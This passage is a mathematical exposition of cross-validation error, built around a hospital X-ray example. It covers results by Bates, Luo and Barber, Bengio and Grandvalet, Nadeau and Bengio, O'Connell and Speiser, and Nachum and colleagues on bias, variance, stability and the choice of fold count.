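Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, divide the gap at the average error of the trained models:

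$$\widehat{R} - R(h_{\text{full}}) = (\widehat{R} - \bar{R}) + \big(\bar{R} - R(h_{\text{full}})\big).$$

The first bracket is noise from testing on a limited number of examples. The second would remain even with unlimited test data, because the fold models differ from the final model. Its mean square and the covariance between the scores of different folds are two of the main terms in their exact formula for the squared gap.

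The estimate and the model's error can be correlated. Nachum and colleagues construct a learner for which the two are equal on every sample. On any training set smaller than the full one, the learner always predicts 0, so its held-out error is the share of 1s in the sample. On the full sample, it returns a classifier designed to have that share as its true error. The learner is impractical, but its existence means that any claim about the covariance has to be about particular learners.

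### Least squares: the estimate is independent of the model's error

Bates and colleagues proved such a claim for ordinary linear regression. Suppose the hospital predicts blood pressure $y_i$ from a list of measurements $x_i$, and the truth is

$$y_i = x_i^\top \theta + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

with independent noise that doesn't depend on the measurements. The hospital fits the coefficients by least squares, which gives $\hat\theta$, and uses squared loss. Write $X$ for the measurements of all the patients. The theorem is that

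$$\widehat{R} \;\perp\; R(h_{\text{full}}) \;\mid\; X,$$

that is, once the measurements are given, the cross-validation average is independent of the fitted model's error. It contains no information about whether this particular fit came out well or badly.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Add $x_i^\top\kappa$ to every label, for any vector $\kappa$. Least squares on any subset of the patients then returns the old coefficients plus $\kappa$. Each held-out prediction moves by the same amount as its label, so the held-out errors and $\widehat{R}$ don't change.
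2. Choose $\kappa = -\hat\theta$. The labels turn into the residuals of the full fit, $r_i = y_i - x_i^\top\hat\theta$. Since $\widehat{R}$ hasn't changed, it depends on the labels only through these residuals.
3. The model's true error is $\sigma^2 + (\hat\theta - \theta)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta - \theta)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the measurements (taken to have mean zero). It depends on the labels only through $\hat\theta$.
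4. For Gaussian noise, the residuals and the fitted coefficients are independent given $X$, a standard fact about least squares. A function of the residuals is therefore independent of a function of the coefficients.

Bates and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of a second dataset. Suppose another researcher takes the same measurements on the same patients but records their blood pressure on a different day, so that only the noise is new. Cross-validation on the researcher's data estimates the error of the hospital's model exactly as well as cross-validation on the hospital's own data.

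The theorem has a consequence for the mean squared error. Let $R_X = \mathbb{E}[R(h_{\text{full}}) \mid X]$ be the model error averaged over the noise in the labels. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{R} - R(h_{\text{full}}))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{R} - R_X)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R(h_{\text{full}}) \mid X)\big].$$

The estimate is closer to $R_X$ than to the error of the actual model, and $R_X$ is close to the pipeline error. If the measurements are Gaussian and their number grows in proportion to the number of patients, the variance of $R_X$ is of order $1/n^2$, while the last term above is of order $1/n$. In that limit the correlation between the estimate and the model error goes to zero even without fixing $X$, so the covariance in the four-part formula disappears.

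To illustrate the theorem, Bates and colleagues simulated 100 observations with 20 independent standard normal features, and drew new labels 2,000 times for each feature matrix. The cross-validation estimate had a lower mean squared error for $R_X$ than for the model's own error, as the theorem implies. Its correlation was below 1% with the model's error and only 8.5% with the average error of the models tested during cross-validation.

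The formulas in their proofs give the model error in this setting a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.09 when the noise variance is 1. The features alone account for a standard deviation of only 0.01. By a rough calculation, the cross-validation average has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so it typically lies about 0.20 from the pipeline error and only slightly farther, about 0.22, from the model error. Most of the distance from the model error is noise in the estimate itself. The practical drawback is that an analyst can't use the estimate to tell a lucky fit from an unlucky one.

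Switching to another standard method doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the bootstrap estimates in the paper and Mallows's $C_p$, a formula that corrects the training error for the number of features. It also covers a single hold-out if the analyst refits the model on all the data afterwards.

### Which parts depend on linear regression

The four-part formula and the minimum gap due to the seed hold for any pipeline with finite variances. Exact independence needs least squares, squared loss, a true linear relationship and Gaussian noise of constant variance. Ridge regression breaks step 1 because its penalty on large coefficients pulls the shifted coefficients back towards zero. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, the correlation between the estimate and the model error was small under a light ridge penalty and rose to as much as 15% under a heavy one. They suggest that a heavily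 penalised model overfits less, which leaves the held-out data "fresher" for the estimate.

The result for logistic regression was similar, but without a proof. The correlation was small but larger than for least squares, and cross-validation estimated the pipeline error slightly more precisely than the model error.

The distinction also matters less when data are plentiful. If the number of features stays fixed while $n$ grows, the standard deviation of the model error shrinks like $1/n$, while that of the cross-validation average shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. With enough patients, the noise in the estimate is therefore much larger than the differences in error between fitted models. Neither result covers neural networks, which are not linear models with a fixed number of features. Experiments are needed to determine whether their errors vary enough to matter.

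### The same average from uniform and from concentrated failures

Mean squared gaps don't show how the gaps are distributed. Suppose two pipelines both have an average failure rate of 1%. Every model from the first fails on 1% of cases, while 99% of models from the second never fail and the other 1% fail on every case. A hospital that reads 10,000 X-rays a year can expect about 100 mistakes a year from any model the first pipeline produces. A model from the second will probably make no mistakes, but has a 1% chance of making 10,000.

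Cross-validation with ten independent runs would estimate an error of about 1% for the first pipeline. For the second, it would estimate 0% in 90% of studies and 10% in most of the others. These estimates are unbiased because they average 1% over many studies, but no single study would produce an estimate near 1%.

Nachum and colleagues analyse a learner whose failures are concentrated in this way. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers from 0 to $q-1$, where $q$ is prime, and the correct label is a weighted sum of them modulo $q$. The learner picks at random among the weightings that fit its training examples. Any two different weightings agree on $1/q$ of the inputs, so each model is either perfect or wrong on a fraction $1 - 1/q$ of inputs.

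With $q = 101$ and $d = 100$, a training set of 100 random examples determines the weights about 99% of the time. Roughly 1% of models are therefore wrong on 99% of inputs, and the rest are perfect. If those 100 examples are all the data, ten-fold cross-validation trains each fold model on 90, which are too few to determine the weights. The fold models are almost certainly wrong, so their average error is about 99%, even though the final model is very probably perfect.

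The individual scores can reveal concentrated failures that the average hides, but only if at least one of the runs is bad. If a share $b$ of runs go bad, the probability that $K$ independent runs include no bad ones is $(1-b)^K$. For 5% bad runs and $K = 20$, that is $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs go bad, the hospital needs 59 runs with no bad ones, since 59 is the smallest $K$ for which $0.95^K$ is at most 0.05.

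| Share of bad runs | Chance that 20 runs miss them | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Roughly $3/b$ runs are needed, assuming that a bad run can be recognised from the held-out data and that one bad run is enough to reject the bound.

It also assumes independent runs. Given the 900 patients, runs with new random splits and new seeds are independent, so 59 clean runs bound the share of bad runs among retrainings on subsets of *these patients*. That is good evidence if bad seeds cause the failures. But the hospital has only one dataset, so if something in the training data causes them, more seeds won't reveal a problem that this dataset doesn't contain.

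### Judging a pipeline takes many training sets

*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) states this difficulty as a theorem. An analyst with $n$ examples wants to certify that the pipeline error at training size $m$ is below a threshold $\tau$. The analyst may run the training code as often as desired, on real or invented data, but may not use theoretical knowledge of how the code works. The test must be valid for every algorithm and every population, meaning that if the pipeline's error is $\tau$ or more, the test certifies it with probability at most $\alpha$.

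For a loss with an upper limit, and with infinitely many possible examples, they prove that a good pipeline receives its certificate with probability at most

$$\alpha\left(\frac{R_{\max} - R_P(m)}{R_{\max} - \tilde\tau}\right)^{n/m}, \qquad \tilde\tau = \tau\left(1 + \frac{1/\alpha - 1}{n}\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest error that any model could have on this population, and $\tilde\tau$ is below $R_{\max}$. For a loss without an upper limit, such as squared error, the probability is never above $\alpha$, so the test is no better than a random draw.

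Suppose the hospital wants to certify an error below 20% with $\alpha = 5\%$, $n = 900$ and $m = 720$, and the image always determines the label, so that $R_{\max} = 1$. If the true pipeline error is 12%, no valid test can certify it with probability above 5.7%. Even for a perfect pipeline, the limit is 6.7%. One fitted model is much easier to certify. If a model trained on 720 X-rays has an error of 12%, a simple test on the other 180 certifies that its error is below 20% almost nine times in ten.

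The proof starts with any good algorithm and builds a bad one that the test can hardly tell apart from it. There are infinitely many possible examples, so the analyst's procedure almost never uses some of them. Luo and Barber pick one such example, change the algorithm so that it returns a terrible model whenever the training set contains this example, and change the population so that the example occurs occasionally. Suppose the original pipeline was perfect. To raise its error to roughly 20%, the example has to appear in about 20% of training sets of 720, and a frequency of one X-ray in 3,200 is enough for that. At this frequency, about 76% of samples of 900 don't contain the example. On those samples the changed pipeline behaves just like the good one, so a test that often certified the good pipeline would too often certify the bad one.

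More data would help, because the hospital could divide it into separate batches of 721 X-rays, train on 720 in each batch, test on the remaining one and count the mistakes across batches. Luo and Barber show that this test is nearly optimal in some settings. In the example above, it needs 14 batches, or about 10,100 X-rays, to certify a perfect pipeline every time. Cross-validation can't replace the extra data, because all its training sets come from the same sample.

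The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible algorithm. Most real training code doesn't collapse because of a single example, and cross-validation may well be accurate for it. But the analyst then has to assume that the code behaves this way, because the 900 X-rays can't establish it.

### How much stability is enough

The natural assumption to add is stability. Many theorems about cross-validation use it, and Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, reviews them. Let $\beta$ be the average absolute change in the loss on a new example when the analyst removes one of the $m$ training examples. Luo and Barber show that, for algorithms without internal randomness,

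$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(h) - R_P(m)\big| \le 2m\beta.$$

If $\beta$ is much smaller than $1/m$, all models have nearly the same error, and testing one of them is enough to judge the pipeline. For $m = 720$, the formula guarantees an average difference of at most one percentage point when $\beta$ is at most 0.0007 points.

A weaker stability assumption may not help at all. If the analyst assumes only that $\beta$ is at most $2/m$ (for 0-1 loss), which is 0.28 points here, the limit on certification is exactly the same as with no assumption. The rare harmful example is still possible under this assumption, because removing one given training example seldom removes the harmful one. The limit therefore disappears only when judging a pipeline is nearly the same as judging a model. Luo and Barber leave open whether other mild assumptions would work better.

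An analyst can't simply check for stability by experiment either. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, studied tests that only run the algorithm and observe its output, and found a similar limit for certifying stability. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) extends the analysis to tests with a limited computing budget, and finds a further limit when the number of evaluations of the fitted models is capped. It may be easier to build stability into the pipeline by averaging many models trained on resampled data, an approach that *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) develops.

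Luo and Barber find the same limits when comparing two pipelines. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025) also shows that a comparison can be unstable when both models are stable. Its example is two fits of the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets some coefficients to zero, with slightly different penalties. The difference between their losses becomes very small as the data grow, and the effect of replacing one training example doesn't shrink fast enough to stay negligible relative to that difference. The usual confidence intervals for the difference are therefore invalid, even though their target is only the average over the models actually trained. Luo and Barber's target, the expected difference over new training sets, is even harder to estimate.

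### Testing the deployed model on new data

A hospital with plenty of new labelled X-rays can avoid most of these problems by testing the deployed model on them. If the model's true error is 12%, the estimate from 1,000 new images has a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points, and the estimate from 10,000 has one of 0.3. The test requires no assumption about stability and involves no difference in training size. In the example with a typical gap of 1.71 points, about 360 new X-rays would give an estimate as accurate as the one from cross-validation.

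When data are scarce, those 360 images have to come out of the training set. The hospital would know the model's error more precisely, but on the learning curve used earlier, $0.05 + 2/\sqrt{m}$, training on 540 images instead of 900 would raise the expected error from 11.7% to 13.6%.

The images must also be new to the model, which is hard to ensure for large models trained on much of the internet. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can learn if the test examples may have been in the training data. An evaluator who sees only the model's outputs on the test set can evaluate the model accurately only when a small number of distinct examples make up nearly the whole distribution, and X-rays are far too varied for that.

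Even a perfect test of one model gives little information about the next retrained model. If 5% of training runs produce a bad model, the model in use today has a 95% chance of being good, so its good result hardly changes the estimate of that 5%. A hospital that retrains every month has a 46% chance of getting at least one bad model within a year. It can test each new model before release, which works especially well against concentrated failures, since a few dozen X-rays are enough to expose a model that fails on half of all cases. But a model that fails on 1% of cases has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on a test of 100 images. The hospital still has to run the training pipeline many times, preferably on data from new patients, to know in advance how often a retrained model will fail the release test.

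## Proofs about the variance of cross-validation

The hospital's five-fold average is the mean of 900 held-out losses. If the losses were independent, this average would have a variance of $\sigma^2/900$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single loss. For 0-1 loss and an error rate of 12%, $\sigma^2 = 0.12 \times 0.88 \approx 0.106$, so the average would have a standard deviation of 1.08 percentage points. But the losses are correlated, and even very weak correlations can change this standard deviation a lot.

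### Why held-out losses are correlated

All images in the same fold are used to test the same model. If its 720 training images happen to produce a poor model, the losses on all 180 held-out images tend to be higher. Images in different folds are used to test different models, but any two of those models share 540 training images, so a few misleading X-rays among those 540 can harm both.

Each image also helps to train the models that are tested on the other folds. If the radiologist has mislabelled an X-ray, it will probably count as an error when the hospital tests a model on it. In the other four runs, training on it makes the model slightly worse on other patients' X-rays.

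### Three covariances

Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, reduced all these dependencies to three numbers. They assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the learning algorithm ignores their order. Swapping two examples within a fold, or swapping two whole folds, then leaves the joint distribution of the losses unchanged. The $n \times n$ covariance matrix of the losses can therefore contain only three distinct values:

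- $\sigma^2$, the variance of one loss
- $\omega$, the covariance of two losses in the same fold
- $\gamma$, the covariance of two losses in different folds.

Write $f = n/k$ for the number of examples in a fold. Each row of the matrix contains $\sigma^2$ once, $\omega$ in $f-1$ places and $\gamma$ in $n-f$ places. Adding up all the entries and dividing by $n^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{R}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{f-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-f}{n}\,\gamma.$$

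The within-fold covariance is the variance of the model error $R(h)$ over repetitions of the study, $\omega = \mathrm{Var}(R(h))$. This is because, once the model is trained, its losses on two new images are independent and both have mean $R(h)$. If model errors have a standard deviation of one percentage point, $\omega$ is 0.0001.

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.000075. Both covariances then correspond to correlations below 0.001, which nobody would notice in a plot. But each loss has 899 partners, and the total is

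$$\frac{0.1056}{900} + \frac{179}{900}\times 0.0001 + \frac{720}{900}\times 0.000075 \approx 0.000197.$$

The standard deviation is now 1.40 points instead of 1.08, so the variance is about two-thirds higher. The between-fold covariance can also be negative, in which case the true variance may be lower than the formula for independent losses gives.

Bengio and Grandvalet simulated ten-fold cross-validation of a linear regression with 30 features. The $\gamma$ term was a large part of the variance in small samples, while the $\sigma^2$ term dominated in large ones. When they added outliers by drawing 5% of the inputs from a distribution with 100 times the variance, the $\gamma$ term was about as large as the $\sigma^2$ term even with 20 training examples per coefficient.

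### One run cannot give an unbiased estimate of its own variance

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator of the variance of cross-validation built from the losses of one run is unbiased for every population. This includes the estimator obtained by estimating the three covariances from those losses and putting them into the formula.

Since the variance depends only on second moments, the useful ingredients are squares and products of losses. The analyst can average the squared losses, the products of pairs in the same fold and the products of pairs in different folds. With $\mu$ for the expected loss, these averages have expectations $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, $\omega + \mu^2$ and $\gamma + \mu^2$. Giving them weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ produces an estimator with expectation

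$$a\sigma^2 + b\,\omega + c\,\gamma + (a+b+c)\,\mu^2.$$

To match the variance formula, the weights must be $a = 1/n$, $b = (f-1)/n$ and $c = (n-f)/n$, which sum to 1. But the unknown $\mu^2$ disappears only if the weights sum to 0, so no weights can both match the formula and eliminate $\mu^2$.

The parity rule from Kearns and Ron shows how badly one run can mislead. All the leave-one-out losses in a run are equal, so the usual standard error is zero, even though the estimate is always off by 50 percentage points.

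Splitting the same 900 images again doesn't help, because it doesn't produce new samples. Using separate training and test sets for every run would make the scores independent. The analyst would then know that $\gamma = 0$, which would remove one of the conflicting requirements. The theorem also doesn't rule out estimators that have a small bias or that rely on assumptions about the learning algorithm.

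### A correction for repeated random splits

Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed an estimator of this second kind for Monte Carlo cross-validation. The analyst makes $J$ random splits, each with $m$ training and $n-m$ test examples, and computes the sample variance $s^2$ of the $J$ scores. Many people would estimate the variance of the average score as $s^2/J$, which is valid when the scores are independent.

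If each score has variance $V$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{R}) = V\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = V(1-\rho).$$

Correlation between the scores increases the variance of their average and makes the scores more alike, so $s^2/J$ underestimates that variance for two reasons. The correct multiplier of $s^2$ is $1/J + \rho/(1-\rho)$. Because $\rho$ can't be determined from the data, Nadeau and Bengio replace it with what they call a "very naive surrogate". They assume that the loss on a test example depends on that example and the size of the training set, but not on which examples the model trained on.

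Each score is then an average of fixed numbers over a random test set, and two scores are correlated only because their test sets overlap. If the fixed numbers have variance $\tau^2$, each score has variance $\tau^2/(n-m)$ and two scores have covariance $\tau^2/n$. The correlation is therefore $(n-m)/n$, the share of the data held out, and the corrected variance is

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n-m}{m}\right).$$

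For ten random splits with 90% of the data for training, the multiplier is $1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211$ instead of 0.1, so the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.11} = 1.45$. If the hospital's ten scores have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, the uncorrected standard error is 1.0 points and the corrected one is 1.5 points.

The difference matters more with more splits. With 1,000 splits, the uncorrected standard error drops to 0.1 points, even though the hospital has collected no new data. The corrected figure drops only to 1.1 points, because the term $1/9$ doesn't depend on the number of splits.

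Nadeau and Bengio expect the assumption to suit simple parametric models and methods that are not very sensitive to changes in the training set, such as support vector machines. They expect it to fail for decision trees, where a slight change in the data can produce a very different tree, and for nearest-neighbour methods with few neighbours. They also offer a more conservative estimator, which runs the procedure separately on the two halves of the data. The smaller training sets should make the variance estimate too large, provided that the variance falls as the training size grows, which they conjecture is usually the case.

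### The two roles of an observation

In November 2026, O'Connell and Speiser published an exact formula for the variance that can be used to tell when such corrections work. They start from the fact that cross-validation uses each example for both training and validation. An example's *validation influence* is the expected loss on it, averaged over training sets. Its *training influence* is the change in expected model error when it is added to the training set, multiplied by $m$ because a single example's effect is typically of order $1/m$.

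Write $\ell_i^\star$ for the validation influence of example $i$ and $\phi_i$ for its training influence. The estimate then splits into

$$\widehat{R} - R_P(m) = \sum_i v_i\big(\ell_i^\star - R_P(m)\big) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i + \text{joint effects},$$

where $v_i$ is the example's share of all the tests and $w_i$ its share of all the training. The joint effects come from two or more examples acting together. In k-fold cross-validation every example has the same share of both, so $v_i = w_i = 1/n$. Since the examples are independent, the variance from single examples is

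$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2\gamma_0}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ are the variances of the two influences across examples, and $\gamma_0$ is the covariance between them (not the $\gamma$ in the earlier formula). The mislabelled X-ray contributes to a positive $\gamma_0$, because it is hard to predict and also harms the model. An image of a rare form of pneumonia could contribute to a negative $\gamma_0$, if models often get it wrong but learn something useful from it.

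This first-order formula is accurate when the variance of the joint effects shrinks faster than $1/n$. The invented figures for the hospital correspond to $\sigma_V^2 = 0.1056$, $\sigma_T^2 = 0.072$ and $\gamma_0 = 0$, which again give a standard deviation of 1.40 points.

The training terms vanish in large samples if the analyst scores the model with the same smooth loss that training minimised. At the minimum, a small shift in the fitted model hardly changes the expected loss, so no single example has much training influence. Logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by log-loss is the standard example. If the analyst scores the same model with another measure, such as the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome), the training terms generally do not vanish. In a simulation with a kernel smoother, O'Connell and Speiser found that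 these terms made up 45% of the first-order variance of the Brier score. A standard error computed from the spread of the losses would have been about a quarter too small.

They also checked the formula against the measured variance over 100,000 simulated datasets. First-order predictions were off by up to 23% at sample sizes from 250 to 1,000. After they added the joint effects of pairs, the measured variance was between 0.99 and 1.06 times the prediction in all 51 comparisons.

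The variance in these proofs covers the data and the splits, with the seeds held fixed or averaged over. If a pipeline draws a new seed in each run, the law of total variance adds one term, the variance of a single score over seeds divided by the number of runs. If changing the seed moves a score by 0.5 points, the hospital's standard deviation with five runs rises only from 1.40 to 1.42. Retraining experiments measure the effect of the seed in real networks.

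### Why k-fold beats random splits of the same size

Random splits test some images more often than others, and this unevenness adds variance. With $p$ for the share of data used for training, $q = 1-p$ and $S$ splits, O'Connell and Speiser show that Monte Carlo cross-validation has an extra first-order variance of

$$\frac{p^2\sigma_V^2 + q^2\sigma_T^2 - 2pq\,\gamma_0}{pq\,nS}.$$

For k-fold the extra term is zero. If the training terms are negligible, ten random 90/10 splits have $1 + 9/10 = 1.9$ times the variance of ten-fold cross-validation, with the same number of trainings and the same training size. It would take 90 random splits to get within 10% of the ten-fold variance. Bootstrap samples have a similar extra term, which also falls in proportion to $1/S$.

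Repeating k-fold with new partitions reduces the variance much less. At a given training size, every design has the same *sampling variance*, which comes from having drawn these 900 patients and not others. The rest of the variance is *split noise* from the random assignment to folds, and repetition reduces only this part. In k-fold, split noise is already small compared with $1/n$ when joint effects are small. The spread between repeated k-fold averages is therefore not a usable standard error, because it measures only split noise.

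The same formulas show when the Nadeau-Bengio correction is exact to first order. The condition is

$$2p\,\gamma_0 = (q-p)\,\sigma_T^2.$$

Both sides vanish in large samples if training minimises the reported loss. Otherwise, 90/10 splits require $\gamma_0 = -0.44\,\sigma_T^2$, meaning that the examples that are hard to predict must on balance be the ones that improve the model. There is no reason to expect exactly this value, and the error can go either way. For the hospital's invented figures, the correction closes about two-thirds of the gap between the uncorrected standard error and the true one:

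| Ten trainings on 90% of the data | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| Random splits, uncorrected formula | 1.03 |
| Random splits, Nadeau-Bengio correction | 1.50 |
| Random splits, true value | 1.74 |
| Ten-fold, true value | 1.40 |

### Does leave-one-out have a high variance?

O'Connell and Speiser reject the argument, made in many textbooks and courses, that leave-one-out has a high variance because its training sets are almost identical. A larger $k$ makes the training sets overlap more, which strengthens the correlation between losses in different folds, but it also means fewer losses share a model. The two effects cancel to first order.

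The hospital's figures show the cancellation. With $\gamma_0 = 0$, the covariance of two losses is approximately $\sigma_T^2$ times the number of training examples their models share, divided by $m^2$. In two-fold cross-validation, two images in the same fold share a model trained on 450 examples, so their covariance is $0.072/450 = 0.00016$. Images in different folds have models that share no training examples, so their covariance is zero. About half of all pairs are in the same fold, so the average covariance is 0.00008. In leave-one-out, every pair has a covariance of about $0.072/900$, which is also 0.00008.

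The ranking therefore depends on smaller terms, of order $1/n^2$. Leave-one-out has no split noise, because there is only one way to leave out each example once. O'Connell and Speiser prove that, up to still smaller terms, no k-fold design has a lower variance than leave-one-out if joint effects are small and the combined influence of an example does not become more variable as the training set grows. The second condition is plausible for most learners, but there are exceptions.

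Even when leave-one-out has lower variance, the difference may be very small. The simplest learner predicts every new value by the mean of the training values. For this learner and normally distributed values, an exact calculation gives five-fold cross-validation about 0.2% more variance than leave-one-out with 900 examples, and about 6% more with 20.

The first condition excludes learners whose output can flip because of one example. Leave-one-out works very badly for the parity rule and poorly for majority vote, a much more ordinary rule discussed below. The textbook warning about overlapping training sets is therefore true for some unstable learners but not in general.

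### Central limit theorems for two targets

If the estimate is approximately normal around its target, its variance is enough to construct a confidence interval. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Several central limit theorems establish this normality in large samples, but the target differs between theorems.

Austern and Zhou proved a central limit theorem in 2020 for the pipeline error at the training size of the runs. According to O'Connell and Speiser, its limiting variance has the same three terms as their own, $\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2\gamma_0$. The theorem requires two kinds of stability. When one training example is replaced, the mean squared change in the loss on a new example must shrink faster than $1/n$. When two are replaced, the mean square of their joint effect, beyond their separate effects, must shrink faster than $1/n^2$.

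The theorem of Bayle and colleagues is about the average error of the trained models. The variance in the theorem contains only the validation term $\sigma_V^2$, because this target depends on which models were trained. If an unlucky training sample makes all five models worse, the estimate and the target both rise. The hospital would use the same losses to report a margin of ±2.1 points for the average error of its five models and ±2.8 points for the pipeline error. The margin for the pipeline error would be the narrower one if $\gamma_0$ were sufficiently negative.

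The moving target also allows a weaker condition, *loss stability*. Replacing one training example changes both the loss on a new example and the model error. The mean square of the difference between these two changes must shrink faster than $1/n$ in the usual case where the model doesn't become perfect. A replacement that raises the loss equally on every case therefore adds nothing to this mean square. Bayle and colleagues construct learning tasks in which the mean square is of order $1/n^2$ while the quantity in Austern and Zhou's first condition is infinite.

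They list nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees, ensembles and stochastic gradient descent (the usual way to train neural networks) among the algorithms with known stability guarantees. Their result also covers leave-one-out and algorithms that depend on the order of the examples. It doesn't contradict Bengio and Grandvalet's impossibility theorem, because the spread of the losses here estimates the variance of $\widehat{R} - \bar{R}$, not of $\widehat{R}$.

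Stability can also give guarantees that don't rely on large samples, but the resulting intervals can be too wide to be useful. For ridge regression, Bayle and colleagues found that the narrowest interval from such a guarantee was 91 times as wide as their widest interval based on the normal distribution.

According to Lei's 2025 review, the two targets agree when, in the terms of O'Connell and Speiser, $\sigma_T^2$ goes to zero, which forces $\gamma_0$ to zero as well. Single training examples then have so little influence on the model error that the trained models' errors differ from the pipeline error by much less than the noise from testing. The margins can have equal widths under a weaker condition, $\sigma_T^2 + 2\gamma_0 = 0$, even when the targets differ.

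O'Connell and Speiser extend results on normality around the pipeline error to Monte Carlo and bootstrap designs, and to some learners with large joint effects. They leave a practical estimator of the full variance for complex learners to future work. Bootstrapping the whole procedure captures the training terms in the variance, but it takes thousands of training runs to make the bootstrap's own random error small.

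All these results require stability, which the analyst usually can't verify but can partly build in by averaging. For outputs between 0 and 1, *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* proves a limit, the same for every base algorithm, on how much the averaged output changes when the data change. This limit applies to the averaged predictor, so the hospital would have to cross-validate and deploy that predictor instead of the original one.

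### Majority vote and the minimax limits

Without stability assumptions, one can ask how accurate cross-validation is in the worst case. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, answer this for the error of the final model. Their test case is a learner that ignores the images and always predicts the more common training label. If every label is a fair coin toss, the true error is 50% whatever the learner predicts. Training size and differences between models then play no part, and the whole mean squared error is the variance of the estimate:

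$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{R}) = \frac{1}{4n} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Cov}(E_1, E_2),$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the scores on two folds. An independent test set of $n$ examples would give only the first term. The covariance is of order $\sqrt{k}/n$, so more folds make the estimate worse. For 900 examples, their formulas give the following typical errors:

| Method | Root-mean-square error (points) |
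|---|---|
| Independent test set of 900 | 1.7 |
| 2-fold | 2.1 |
| 5-fold | 2.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 8.3 |

Most of the leave-one-out estimate's mean squared error comes from exact ties. Suppose 450 labels are positive and 450 negative. Removing a positive label leaves a negative majority, so the learner predicts "negative" and is wrong. Removing a negative label does the reverse, so every prediction is wrong and the estimate is 100%. Ties occur in only 2.7% of samples, but the estimate is then off by 50 percentage points.

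This is also why the first-order theory doesn't apply. A single label, positive or negative, has an expected loss of almost exactly one half and no effect on the true error, so the first-order variance is practically zero and the variance comes from joint effects instead.

The example leads to a bound for a large class of learners, the *empirical risk minimisers*, which choose the model with the fewest training errors from a fixed set. If the set contains two models that disagree on some image, imagine a population in which every X-ray is that image and the labels are coin tosses. The learner then has to follow the majority. For every such learner and every $k$, the worst population therefore gives

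$$\max_{\text{populations}} \mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{R} - R(h_{\text{full}}))^2\big] \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{n}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. If the number of folds grows with the sample, cross-validation can't guarantee the $1/n$ rate of an independent test set. With a fixed number of folds, the bound allows that rate but not the same accuracy. On the coin-toss population, even the best choice, two folds, has $1 + 2/\pi \approx 1.64$ times the mean squared error of an independent test set of $n$ examples. The earlier paper by Nachum and colleagues, from 2025, had singled out three folds, which minimise the covariance but not the total error.

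The 2025 paper also contains a learner for which cross-validation is even less efficient. The learner uses a coarser version of the parity rule: it counts the positive labels, divides the count by the square root of the fold size, rounds down, and predicts one label if the result is even and the other if it is odd. On coin-toss labels, the covariance between two fold scores is about 17% of the variance of one score, however much training data the runs share. Averaging over many folds therefore removes at most about five-sixths of the variance of a single hold-out of the same fold size, and the mean squared error is of order $k/n$.

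Nachum and colleagues also correct a 1997 theorem of Kearns and Ron, which stated that leave-one-out can be accurate only if removing one example rarely changes the model error by much. Kearns and Ron's proof uses the fact that the average gap between the estimate and the final model's error equals the average change in model error. They then assume that large positive changes are enough to make this average large, but negative changes can cancel them. For example, the average is zero if the change is +1 half the time and −1 otherwise.

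Stability is sufficient in the theorems above, but it is not necessary in general. For the impractical learner described earlier, the cross-validation estimate equals the true error on every sample, even though removing one of two examples changes the model's error by 25 percentage points on average.

Existing stability bounds can also get worse as the number of folds falls, even when the actual estimate gets better. This happens with a majority vote, because removing a larger fold is more likely to change the vote.

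### Choosing the number of folds

No value of $k$ is best for every learner. Leave-one-out is the safest choice for the modular-sum learner of the previous section, which needs a minimum number of examples to work, but the worst choice for the majority vote. Bengio and Grandvalet found no general trend in their regressions with 120 examples, where the lowest variance could occur at leave-one-out or at an intermediate number of folds.

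For a learner that satisfies the conditions of O'Connell and Speiser, the variance hardly depends on $k$, so the choice of $k$ comes down to bias and computing time. Suppose the hospital has time to train ten models. On the learning curve used earlier, $0.05 + 2/\sqrt{m}$, ten-fold cross-validation overstates the final model's expected error by 0.4 percentage points, and five-fold repeated twice overstates it by 0.8. Under one further condition on how pairs of examples interact, the single ten-fold run also has lower variance. Leave-one-out would remove nearly all the remaining bias, but it would require training 900 models.

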